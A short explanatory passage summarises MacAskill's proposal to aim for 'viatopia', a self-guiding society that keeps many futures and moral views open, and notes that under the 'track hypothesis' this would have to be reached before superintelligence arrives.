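MacAskill thinks people should assume that they have almost no idea what the ideal future would look like. So he proposes that they aim for *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society would face very little risk of destruction, let many moral views flourish, keep many possible futures open and make its major decisions thoughtfully.

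This goal requires people to know much less about what they want, but they may have little time to reach it. If the track hypothesis is right, the values dominant when superintelligence arrives will determine where the world ends up, so people would have to reach viatopia before then or build a superintelligence that aims to keep the choice open.
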